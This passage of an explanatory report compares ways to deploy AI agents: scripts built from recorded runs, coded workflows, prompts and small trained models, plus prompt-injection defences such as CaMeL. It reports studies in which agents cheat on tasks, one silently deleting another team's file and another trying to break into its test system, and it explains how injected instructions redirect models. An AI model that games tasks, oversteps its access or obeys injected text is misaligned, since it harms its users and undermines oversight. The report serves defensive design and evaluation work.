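Ming and colleagues also simulated several policies for deciding when to build a program, using the order in which tasks arrived in real logs. Trying to build a program as soon as there were enough recorded runs cost more than always using the agent, because many kinds of task did not recur often enough. Their own policy, which also weighs likely reuse against the cost of failed attempts, saved 17% on average. Likewise, the shop should build a script for stuck parcels only if it expects enough future ones to justify the work.

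### What 10 or 50 clean runs can show

The promotion thresholds allow quite high failure rates, even though they sound cautious. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. For more than about 30 runs, the bound is close to 3/*n*. Medical researchers use this approximation to bound the rate of side effects that did not appear in a trial (*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the reasoning).

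| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These are upper bounds, not estimates. A template with 10 clean runs probably fails much less than 26% of the time, but the runs alone do not rule that rate out. Some designs require even less evidence. *Good to Go* (2026) describes a system that records a single run of a scheduled task and replays it, which is reasonable only if the task hardly changes between runs.

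The count of runs is also weaker evidence than the formula implies. Fifty faults in the same model of router during one bad week are not fifty independent trials. The trials must also resemble the cases that the mechanism will handle later, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, requires for drawing conclusions from any clean safety test. The 50 runs also come from the hybrid, while the script that replaces it is new software with no live runs. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that a change of software can invalidate an earlier reliability claim. The tests only partly make up for the lack of live runs, because the software generates them from the same successful runs of the hybrid.

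A template can become a hybrid after only 10 successful runs. In Malik's list, the main control on damage then changes from a person's approval to schema validation. Schema validation checks that a command has the right form, so it would reject a refund of "abc" dollars but accept a refund of $500 to the wrong customer.

Showing that a script fails less than 0.1% of the time would take two months of clean runs if the fault it handles occurs 50 times a day, and 58 years if the fault occurs weekly. For rarer faults, the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The shop can replay a refund script on thousands of old requests in a few minutes without issuing any refunds, but a network team cannot so easily replay repairs that change real devices. In both cases a person can read the script, which may be only a page long, and Malik's requirement that someone review the logic probably gives more assurance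 than the count of 50.

### When a script stops working

Azure's platform moves a script or hybrid back towards the agent if it fails to run, violates a safety rule or stops passing its tests. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a network command's output. The script could no longer read the output and failed, so the platform demoted it to a hybrid, in which the model could interpret the new format. After a series of clean runs, the platform promoted it again.

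This worked because the failure was obvious. If the update had instead swapped two columns of numbers, the script would have read the wrong column without raising an error, and tests built from the old format would still have passed. Malik calls silent failure on unforeseen cases the typical weakness of rule-based automation, and Ming and colleagues say silent failures in their own programs need further study.

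Checking the outcome catches some of these errors. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes how the platform tests a device's health after each repair and reverses the change if the test fails. This can catch a repair that leaves a device worse off, but not a needless repair to a device that stays healthy. Similarly, the shop can compare each payment with the order, but this misses any customer who leaves after the script wrongly refuses them.

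After a failure and a fix, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start counting clean runs again from zero. Littlewood and Wright showed this in 1997, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains. Each failure kept in the count raises the total number of runs required. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns the testing of learned control systems, showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

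### Whether the scripts are safer than the agent

Malik argues that every promotion preserves or improves safety. All three types of run leave a full record, and reproducibility rises from about 50% to 100%. Engineers can also check a script before it runs, but can only supervise an agent while it works.

The last point is a real advantage, as it is for any simple program. Reproducibility is weaker evidence, because a script can be wrong in the same way every time. If the agent treated gift-wrapped goods as opened in 50 refund requests, its classifications would be consistent, and the script based on them would keep refusing refunds for gift-wrapped goods. A repeatable mistake is easier to find and fix than an occasional one, but it affects every matching case until someone finds it.

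The results from Azure are inconclusive because they come from one organisation and have no comparison group, as Malik acknowledges. The platform took unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, with no effect that customers could see, but Malik does not give separate error rates for scripts, hybrids and agents.

Ming and colleagues compared programs and agents on the same inputs. Six programs for phone tasks succeeded in 178 of 180 runs, and the agents succeeded in 157. Most of the difference came from one calendar task, on which the program succeeded in all 30 runs and the agent in 14. On the other five tasks, the programs succeeded in 148 of 150 runs and the agents in 143. The comparison included only programs that had already passed a check, and each still used a model call to extract details such as the date from the request. The result supports replacing an agent with a program that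 passes its checks, but it does not show that most agent tasks can become programs.

### Writing the order of steps in code from the start

A deployer who already knows the procedure can script it without waiting for an agent to discover it. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that loops, branches and the order of steps belong in ordinary code, with the model called only for work that needs judgement. In their example, the task is to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. A model in charge of the whole task might fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. A three-line loop goes through all eight pages and calls the model once for each summary.

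Qi and colleagues say that a stronger model cannot remove this problem, because it still has some chance of error at each step. They are right that only code guarantees the loop, but the benefit depends on the length of the task. If a model chooses the next page correctly 99.9% of the time, it gets through eight pages without an error 99% of the time, but through 800 pages only 45%. The loop also doesn't make the summaries more accurate.

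As evidence, Qi and colleagues report results for an agent of this design that operates a computer through its screen. It completed 86.8% of tasks in three areas of the OSWorld benchmark within 15 steps, while the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 72.1% with up to 100 steps in an ordinary agent design. The second figure comes from a public leaderboard, not a side-by-side test, so other differences between the two systems may explain part of the gap. They accept that putting a model in charge may work better for exploratory work with no known structure.

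In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested a similar design at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. An expert writes the procedure as code, and the model handles limited tasks within it. On a travel-planning benchmark, 35.56% of its plans met every requirement, against 18.00% for ATLAS, a multi-agent system using the same model. They count 11 violations of commonsense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, against 275 for ATLAS. But they also report that only 54% of their plans met all the commonsense rules, which would imply more than 450 violations in 1,000 plans. The pass rates are therefore safer to rely on than the violation counts.

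Their system violated the traveller's stated requirements, such as a budget, 336 times, compared with 265 for ATLAS. The code enforced the commonsense rules but had few checks for stated requirements. Fixing the order of steps therefore helped less where nobody had written the relevant check.

To test whether the code did better only because it contained rules that the other systems lacked, Qiu and colleagues put the same rules into the other systems' prompts and ran all of them on 100 tasks. The best of the others scored 24.5 and the coded procedure scored 37.2. These scores are hard to interpret, because the stated scoring formula would give about 64 and 71 on the main results. The test still suggests that enforcing a rule in code works better than stating it in a prompt, at least on this benchmark. However, a workflow can also do worse than an agent with written instructions, as the next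 section describes.

The clearest example comes from Alibaba's operations. When a Java program runs out of memory, engineers save a copy of its memory to find the cause. This briefly freezes the program, and customers notice the delay if the machine is still serving them. About six times a quarter, the copy was made on a machine still in use. Qiu and colleagues added a check that blocks the copy until the machine has stopped receiving traffic, and these incidents fell to zero. The check needs no model and would be just as useful if an agent were doing the work.

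Some tasks already have fixed stages. Customs officers classify goods by chapter, then heading, then subheading, and *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes a workflow that follows the same order. Officers can see which tariff notes led to each decision. The workflow's first answer matched the benchmark's six-digit code only 64.2% of the time, because each stage depends on the model's judgement.

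Such procedures now take less work to write because a model can draft the code. The memory procedure at Alibaba is 332 lines long. Of 53 workflows that people there wrote with an agent's help, more than 90% passed a basic test and a reviewer's check within five rounds of revision. Some of the others had contradictory business rules, and the people responsible for those rules had to resolve the conflict before anyone could write the code.

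## Choosing between a workflow, written instructions and a small trained model

The refund shop can apply its written procedure in three ways. It can write code that gives the model one step at a time. It can paste the whole procedure into the model's prompt and let the model decide which step to take next. Or it can train a small model on example conversations until the model follows the procedure without instructions. Researchers compared all three on the same tasks in 2026, and putting the procedure in the prompt worked best.

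### The same procedure in code and in a prompt

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, drew three customer-service procedures as flowcharts: booking a trip (14 steps), fixing a fault in the video-call program Zoom (14 steps) and processing an insurance claim (55 steps). Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the agent in two arrangements. In the first, LangGraph, a popular framework for building workflows, tracked the current step and added only that step's instructions to the prompt. At each fork in the flowchart, it made an extra call to the model, which read the conversation and picked a branch. In the second, the model had the entire flowchart in its prompt, with no framework steering it.

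Each arrangement handled 200 conversations per procedure. Claude Sonnet also played the customers, working from a short description of each customer's situation and manner. It then scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria. One criterion, task success, was whether the agent had followed the procedure through to an end, and Dennis and colleagues counted a conversation as a failure if it scored 3 or less on this.

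| Procedure | Arrangement | Failures | Model calls per conversation | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Steered | 24% | 10.8 | $0.077 |
| Travel | Whole procedure in prompt | 11.5% | 8.7 | $0.103 |
| Zoom | Steered | 9% | 9.4 | $0.054 |
| Zoom | Whole procedure in prompt | 0.5% | 6.9 | $0.076 |
| Insurance | Steered | 17% | 17.3 | $0.174 |
| Insurance | Whole procedure in prompt | 5% | 10.0 | $0.223 |

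The prompt also averaged higher on every criterion for every procedure. It cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much despite needing fewer calls, because each call included the whole flowchart. For insurance, it cost an extra 4.9 cents per conversation and had 12 fewer failures per hundred conversations, so each failure avoided cost about 41 cents, compared with about 26 cents for Zoom and 21 cents for travel. Most businesses would lose at least that much from a failed conversation.

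A model that scores its own conversations may favour its own style, so Dennis and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score all 1,200 again. The prompted agent scored significantly higher in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and the steered agent in none. The prompted agent's lead on natural-sounding conversation almost disappeared. On handling surprises, GPT-4.1 scored the steered agent very slightly higher for Zoom and insurance, but those differences could be due to chance.

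The failure rates depend on the judge, however. GPT-4.1 gave the steered travel conversations an average of 4.69 for task success. If 24% of them had scored 3 or less, the average could not have exceeded 4.52, even if all the others had scored 5. By GPT-4.1's scores, at most 15.5% of the steered conversations failed, compared with at most 5.5% of those with the procedure in the prompt. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the 24% figure.

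### Why the steered conversations failed

Dennis and colleagues blame the architecture, arguing that an agent that sees only one step's instructions at a time loses track of the whole conversation, and that every branch is another chance to choose wrongly. In insurance, choosing the wrong claim type at the start led to the wrong questions and then to the wrong decision on coverage. In travel, some conversations ended too early, and in others the agent kept asking for details that the customer had already given. They expect the same problems in any system that supplies instructions step by step and uses a model to choose the branches.

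The conversations that Dennis and colleagues print are weak evidence for this explanation. In the travel example, the simulated customer calls €2,600 the total for four people, and says it is per person only after the steered agent has treated it as the total. Dennis and colleagues attribute the agent's reading to information lost between steps. In the Zoom example, both agents tell the customer to check the same microphone permission. The other agent's customer finds it switched off, which solves the problem, but the steered agent's customer replies that it is already on, so the steered agent has a different fault to find. Differences like these should roughly even out over 200 conversations, so they don't cast much doubt on the totals.

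A result from the same group's next paper is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Using the same travel flowchart and judge, they guided a much smaller model step by step with their own code instead of LangGraph. It failed in only 4.5% of conversations, against 24% for Claude Sonnet under LangGraph, though its lower average score (3.93 against 4.17) means it seldom did very well. Some of Claude Sonnet's failures may therefore come from the way this particular LangGraph system was built.

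### What the result means for fixed scripts

The steered system gave up the model's view of the whole procedure but still relied on the model to choose each branch, so, unlike a fixed script, it was not deterministic. The number of calls implies roughly four such choices in an average insurance conversation. If the model got each one wrong 4.5% of the time, those errors alone would spoil 17% of conversations.

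Ordinary code could have made some of these choices. The first branch in the travel procedure depends on whether the customer has supplied a destination, dates, the number of travellers and a budget. A model could copy those four details into a form, and code could check for empty fields. Dennis and colleagues did not test this kind of workflow, which is closer to what Anthropic meant by "workflow" in 2024.

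Their scores also don't measure what a refund shop most needs to know. The agents had no tools, so they could not pay the wrong person or change the wrong record. In one insurance conversation, the agent told the customer that it had confirmed the policy, although it had no policy records to check, and it still received full marks for task success. The customers could be vague or sceptical, but none tried to defraud the company. A customer who did might persuade the model to ignore a refund limit written in its prompt, so the shop's $95 cap belongs in the payment system.

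Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their procedures and customers were artificial and that they tested only one framework, LangGraph. The procedure also has to fit in the prompt, though their largest took up only about 2% of the space. They accept that steering may still help weaker models, tasks that need different models for different steps, and agents that work with databases and other outside systems. A refund desk works with at least two such systems, the order records and the payment system.

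Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia tested agents on work of that kind in *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026). They used ten business processes, such as fulfilling an online order, in which the inputs fully determine the correct path. Two general coding assistants and the researchers' own specialised system each built agents to carry out the processes, and the agents chose their own tool calls. Over about 30,000 test cases, agents from the specialised system made exactly the prescribed calls 58% of the time, compared with 49% and 38% for agents from the two coding assistants.

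The most common error was a missing call. Agents built by the coding assistants tended to answer as soon as they had enough information, without finishing the prescribed sequence. In the shop, the missing call might be the fraud check, and the conversation with the customer would still read normally. Salesforce moved towards scripted agents partly because of skipped instructions, as a later section covers. GPT-4.1 did the marking here too, so some of the reported errors may be marking mistakes.

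Borman and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed graph in ordinary code could run all ten processes. They used agents because agents cope better when a customer corrects an earlier answer, and because staff who don't program can edit a prompt. Those are good reasons to use a model for the conversation, but the model need not decide whether the fraud check happens. The shop could put the whole procedure in the prompt, so that the model can discuss any part of it sensibly, and have the payment code refuse any refund without a recorded date check and fraud check. No experiment here tests that combination, but it keeps the advantage Dennis and colleagues found and removes the most damaging of the errors Borman and colleagues counted.

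### Training the procedure into a small model

A long prompt makes every call more expensive, and the shop has to send its procedure to another company's servers. In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) removed the procedure from the prompt by training it into a small model's weights, the trained numbers inside a model that are also called parameters.

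The method starts with the same flowcharts. Software picks a path through a flowchart and a made-up customer, and Claude Sonnet writes a conversation that follows the path. The researchers then train a small open model on these conversations, adjusting all its weights. The finished model gets a one-line prompt, such as "You are a helpful travel booking assistant", and has to continue the conversation the way the training examples did. For travel, the researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 1,900 conversations. For the other two tasks, they used a model with 8 billion parameters, with 6,264 conversations for Zoom and 2,700 for insurance.

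| Measure | Procedure | Small trained model | Steered Claude Sonnet | Claude Sonnet with procedure in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, judged by Claude | Travel | 5.5% | 24% | 11.5% |
| | Zoom | 11% | 9% | 0.5% |
| | Insurance | 9% | 17% | 5% |
| Task success out of 5, judged by GPT-4.1 | Travel | 4.34 | 4.69 | 4.88 |
| | Zoom | 4.49 | 4.60 | 4.86 |
| | Insurance | 4.16 | 4.64 | 4.79 |

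Dennis and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter model reached 87–98% of the quality of Claude Sonnet with the procedure in its prompt, and that it was competitive with steered Sonnet. The percentages slightly overstate its quality because the scale starts at 1, so the worst possible conversation would still score 20% of a perfect one. GPT-4.1 also rated the small model less favorably than Claude did, and scored it below steered Sonnet on task success in all three procedures. Claude may have rated it more favorably because Claude wrote the conversations used to train it.

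These scores can miss factual errors, as one of the printed examples shows. A customer wants to visit Japan during a festival, and the small travel model recommends the Gion Festival "in late May/early June", although it takes place in July. The model plans the trip around the festival and writes that everything is confirmed, and the conversation gets 5 out of 5 for task success. The accuracy criterion might not catch the mistake either, because it covers whether the agent used the customer's own details correctly.

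#### What it costs

Dennis and colleagues calculate that a conversation costs 128 to 462 times as much with the procedure in Sonnet's prompt as with the small model. A travel conversation costs 13.3 cents with Sonnet and a tenth of a cent with the small model. Creating the training data and training the model cost $50 to $80 in total, and the savings on travel or Zoom would cover that after roughly 400 to 800 conversations.

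These savings depend on keeping the machine busy. The calculation assumes a processor rented at $2.50 an hour that answers many customers at once, and a cost of a tenth of a cent per conversation implies about 2,500 conversations an hour. Running the processor all month would cost the refund shop about $1,800, while Sonnet would handle its 10,000 monthly requests for $1,330 at the travel price. The shop would need about 13,500 conversations a month to break even, or it could switch the machine off at night and make customers who write then wait. A company with a million conversations a month would save a great deal.

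#### What happens when the procedure changes

If the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, a programmer changes one number in a script, or a manager changes one line in a prompt. With a trained model, the shop has to generate new conversations and retrain. This is quick enough for most businesses. Dennis and colleagues estimate that the whole cycle takes 30 to 50 minutes with eight top-end processors, or three to four hours with one older processor.

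Testing is the harder part. Editing one number in a script leaves the other lines unchanged, but retraining can change any of the model's behaviour, so the shop can't assume its earlier test results still hold. The 30-to-50-minute cycle includes a check on only 50 conversations. If the failure rate had doubled from 5% to 10%, about five of the 50 would fail instead of two or three, and chance alone often produces a difference that small. For a proper check, someone would have to judge several hundred conversations.

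LoRA, a cheaper way to train, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. It doesn't seem to work for this purpose. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026), a companion paper, models trained this way scored only 2.10 to 2.54 out of 5 for task success, about half the score of full training. Training eight times as many additional weights did not help. The models still brought at least 95% of conversations to some kind of ending. They could still chat but had not learned the procedure, so a manager who checked only whether conversations finished would have missed the problem.

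Full training produces a model that is cheap to run and can stay on the shop's own machines, but people can no longer read the procedure it follows. That is a loss compared with a prompt, and a bigger one compared with the scripts that Azure extracts from its agents' runs. The trained model can still write any sentence, including a promise of a refund that the policy forbids. It does a single task, but it isn't a narrow model in the sense used here, because nothing limits its outputs.

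### When a narrow model is good enough

The shop's message sorter, with its four labels, is a narrow model. Small models do this sort of work well when the labels are fixed, the shop has plenty of correctly labelled examples, and new messages resemble the old ones. In *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models in Text Classification*, Bucher and Martini (2024) compared small models trained on labelled texts with GPT-4 and Claude Opus working from instructions alone. The small models were better at sorting texts by sentiment, emotion and political position. Those large models are now several generations old, and current ones may well have caught up. A shop that already has labelled messages can compare a small model with a current large one in an afternoon.

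LoRA works well for narrow tasks, although it failed to teach procedures. In *LoRA Land*, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used it to train 310 models, each on one of 31 tasks, and the models beat GPT-4 by 10 points on average. LoRA probably does better on narrow tasks because a label depends only on the message, whereas a model following a procedure must also keep track of which stage it has reached.

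*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, is the best-known case for using small models inside agents. It argues against sending every request an agent makes to the same large general model. Most of these requests are repetitive and limited in scope, such as turning a sentence into a correctly formatted tool call. A small model, which in 2025 meant one with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, can learn such a job from examples and do it faster and more cheaply. The paper cites xLAM-2-8B, a model that Salesforce trained to call tools, which beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at that task. To switch to small models, the paper proposes that developers record an agent's calls, group similar ones, train a small model for each group and repeat as new data arrives.

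The NVIDIA researchers estimated that small models could take over about 40%, 60% and 70% of the calls in three open-source agents. They based these figures on how the agents are built and did not test them by replacing the calls. The paper also considers the objections that large models may always understand language better and that a big provider serving many customers can keep its machines busier than a small company can. The shop's $1,800 processor illustrates the second objection, which is a strong one for any business of that size.

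*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, a 2025 survey, similarly recommends small models by default, with large ones as a fallback for the hardest cases, including long chains of reasoning and safety-critical judgement. Tasks that require broad general knowledge may be another hard case. On Zoom support, the 8-billion-parameter model trained by Dennis and colleagues came closest to Sonnet in sounding natural and lagged most in accuracy, which they attribute to its smaller stock of general knowledge.

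A fallback is useful only if something detects the hard cases. A classifier usually gives a score with each label, and the shop can use labelled messages to choose a cutoff, passing on any message that scores below it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sorter labels 930 of 1,000 test messages correctly, including 792 of the 800 that score above 0.9. If the shop accepts those 800 labels and sends the other 200 messages to a clerk or a larger model, the sorter handles 80% of the messages with a 1% error rate. Both figures can change if customers start writing about something new, such as a product recall, because the sorter may give a wrong label a high score. The shop should therefore have a clerk check a few of the accepted messages every week.

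### Models that a person can read

Even a small language model has billions of weights, but some models are simple enough to print on a card. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that serious decisions about people should use these simple models wherever possible. The usual alternative is to keep a complex model and add a second, simpler one to explain it. Rudin objects that the explanation cannot be fully faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the complex model. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

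Rudin's main evidence concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its formula is secret, and it can draw on more than 100 pieces of information. Rudin and colleagues wrote a program that searches for short lists of rules, and ran it on records from Broward County, Florida. The program produced three rules, which predict a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. It was about as accurate as COMPAS.

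Both were wrong for roughly one person in three, so the list is still not a good basis for sentencing. But anyone can see that it treats young men more harshly than young women and can object, while a defendant cannot check how COMPAS reached its score. Rudin also gives a reason to expect similar results elsewhere, which is that for many problems with noisy data, many quite different models fit about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

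London (2019) defended opaque models in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium. They relied on trials showing that the drugs helped. London argues that careful testing can justify an opaque model in the same way, and that patients would be worse off if doctors gave up accuracy for an explanation.

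Readable models can also disappoint in use. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had more information to take in.

The two positions conflict only where the readable model is less accurate. Rudin's claim is strongest for data that comes in labelled columns. A refund desk has columns for the order's age, the price and the customer's earlier refunds, so a short list of rules might detect fraud about as well as a large model. The shop can test both on the same past cases. If they tie, the shop should choose the rules, because a clerk can tell a customer why a claim was refused and a manager can correct a bad rule directly.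 If the large model catches far more fraud, London's argument is stronger, as long as the shop keeps testing the model. When a claim includes a customer's letter, which the rules can't read, a model can give the letter one of four labels, and the rules can use that label as another column.

### A weaker agent is not a narrow model

Using a less capable mechanism is different from running the same agent on a cheaper, weaker model, which recent tests suggest can make matters worse. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures, among other things, how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available to the public, cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of faster and cheaper models, cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far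 Less Than Rivals*).

The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with whatever scores the task, crossing a boundary, or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A refund agent that closes difficult requests to empty its queue would be cheating in much the same way.

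Low capability does not cause the cheating, though. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7, which is not a budget model, cheated in 50.9% of runs. Gray Swan's figures for two Gemini 4 models that Google released six days apart are 8.0% and 18.6%. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model AISI examined in its own tests of hacking skill tried to cheat, with no clear trend as capability rose. AISI concludes that how a developer trains a model has a large influence. Among the models listed in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI's rates ranged from 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each. The two sets of tests are too different to compare their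 percentages directly.

A low rate of cheating also does not show how much harm an agent could do. AISI points out that a more capable model may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect. One of its tests was impossible to solve because of a mistake in the set-up. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's testing system. Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was little help, since they described it as wrong less than half the time.

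If part of the refund job needs an agent, the shop should choose the model that behaves best in tests resembling its own work, which will often be one of the stronger, more expensive ones. It should limit the harm through measures such as the caps and permissions described earlier. The message sorter's restriction to four labels would also work on a large model. If the shop used GPT-6.2 Astra as its sorter and discarded any reply other than one of the four labels, the worst Astra could do through that channel would be to choose the wrong label.

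## Restricting the language in which a model can act

A model that can only return one of four labels is fairly safe to use on messages from strangers, but it can't look up an order or write a reply. Several research groups have designed systems that let a model do more while still limiting what it can express after it has read text from outside.

The limit is there because of prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the two. If an email contains a sentence worded as an order, the model may carry it out with whatever permissions the user has given it. Developers train models to ignore such sentences and add filters to catch them, which helps but doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites tests in which attackers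 got past twelve recent defences by adapting to each one. Most of those defences had been reported to allow almost no successful attacks.

### Four designs for an email assistant

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) assumes that a model will sometimes obey instructions injected into the text it reads. It proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, the surrounding system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. Four of its designs can be roughly ordered from most to least restrictive, and an email assistant illustrates the differences.

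Suppose a kettle supplier emails the refund shop to ask how many of its kettles customers returned last month. The manager tells the assistant to answer. The figures are in weekly emails from the warehouse, in a mailbox that also holds contracts with other suppliers and customers' addresses.

The most restrictive design lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions that programmers have written in advance, such as "send the standard acknowledgement" and "forward to the warehouse". The model matches the manager's request to one of these actions and never receives the result. The supplier's email cannot influence the model, because the model never receives it. The model can still pick the wrong action, and a stranger's text can still mislead it if the manager pastes that text into the request. The assistant can answer the supplier only if a programmer has already built an action that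 looks up returns and fills in a template. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that this design moves most of the work to whoever writes the actions.

In a less restrictive design, the model writes a plan before it reads any outside data, and the system allows only the steps in that plan. Here the plan would be to read the supplier's email, search the mailbox for the warehouse reports, draft a reply, and send it to the supplier. Text in the supplier's email cannot add a step that deletes messages or writes to someone else.

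The text can still affect what happens within each step. Suppose it leads the model to write that the shop accepts a 10% price rise. The assistant reads, searches, drafts and sends as planned, and the reply goes to the right address, but the reply makes a promise the manager never agreed to. The text might also lead the model to search for a rival's contract instead of the returns figures. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent summarises a report from a website and emails the summary to a chief executive. Whoever controls the website can mislead the chief executive without changing the plan.

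Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a fixed plan limits an email assistant fairly little, because the order of its actions should rarely depend on what an email says. A fixed plan is more limiting in work such as sorting files, where the result of one command often determines the next. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest letting the agent write a new plan when a step fails. This makes the agent more useful, but if the planner reads the outside data that caused the failure, that data can shape the new plan and the original protection is lost.

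The next design divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a placeholder name, which the privileged model can use without seeing the answer. In the shop, the privileged model would request a draft reply, receive a placeholder for it, and call a tool to send the placeholder's contents to the supplier.

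This keeps the supplier's text away from the model that holds the tools, but it doesn't protect the draft. The quarantined model may have read the supplier's email and the warehouse reports together, so it can put a false promise or a private figure into the reply. The separation gives much stronger protection if the quarantined model is only allowed to return something like a number or a yes or no. The drawback is that the planner can't see anything else the supplier wrote, such as a request for a phone call.

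The least restrictive of the four designs lets the model write a program, with loops and branches, in a limited language. The program can call tools and can call a quarantined model to read outside text. For the supplier's question, it might look like this:

```
reports = search_mail(from="warehouse", subject="weekly returns")
total = 0
for report in reports:
    total = total + ask_reader("Kettles returned?", report, whole_number)
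send_email(to=contacts["kettle supplier"],
           body="Kettles returned last month: " + str(total))
```

Unlike a simple list of steps, this program can handle any number of reports. It doesn't read the supplier's email, and a hostile warehouse report could at worst make the total wrong. But this protection depends on how the program uses the data. A program that asked the quarantined model to "write a suitable reply" would be as exposed to false promises as the fixed plan. To get the safer program, the manager has to ask for one number, which requires knowing what the supplier wants before the assistant starts.

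All four versions of the assistant rely on a trustworthy person giving the instructions. At the refund desk the instructions come from customers, some of whom want money the shop doesn't owe them. For customer service, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the fixed list of actions and a rule that limits the assistant to the logged-in customer's orders. They also suggest deleting the customer's message once the model has turned it into a database query. The model then writes its reply from the query and the result, so a customer cannot use the original message to make it promise a discount.

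### How CaMeL labels data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, the best-known program-writing system. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python without features such as open-ended "while" loops. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls. The program calls a quarantined model to extract information from outside text.

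CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The label on a computed value depends on the labels of the values it was computed from. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that takes the tool, its input values and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that allows a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source.

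The labels address the weakness that a fixed plan leaves open because they apply to the data used in each action. In the kettle program, the supplier's address comes from the manager's own contact list, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient would allow it. But the total comes from warehouse emails that only shop staff may read, so a policy that checks whether the recipient may read the contents would block the message, even though the manager asked for it and it would do no harm. The manager would have to approve the message or change the labels on the reports.

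Labels can get lost when one system passes data to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents and keeps the labels on values that pass between them. Without the labels, an agent could receive a stranger's text from another agent and treat it as an instruction. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before it sees the screen, the planner has to write a program with branches for what the screen might show.

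### What the checks cost

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for a system with no defence. AgentDojo is a benchmark of banking, travel, office and chat tasks with injected instructions in some of the data. In later tests with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, Nikolaou and colleagues found that CaMeL completed only 49 of 97 tasks when nobody was attacking it. In 22 of the others, the program ran but did not do what the user wanted, a planning failure that a stronger model might avoid. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks, although none of 629 attacks on it succeeded. The SecureClaw system, which chooses one tool call at a time as ordinary agents do, completed 59, but a few attacks on it succeeded.

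These tests used different models and settings, so they do not show how much of the loss comes from the policy checks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured this in *The LLMbda Calculus* by running CaMeL with and without the checks. They ran each of the benchmark's 16 banking tasks three times and compared CaMeL with Randori, an agent they had built in a new restricted language.

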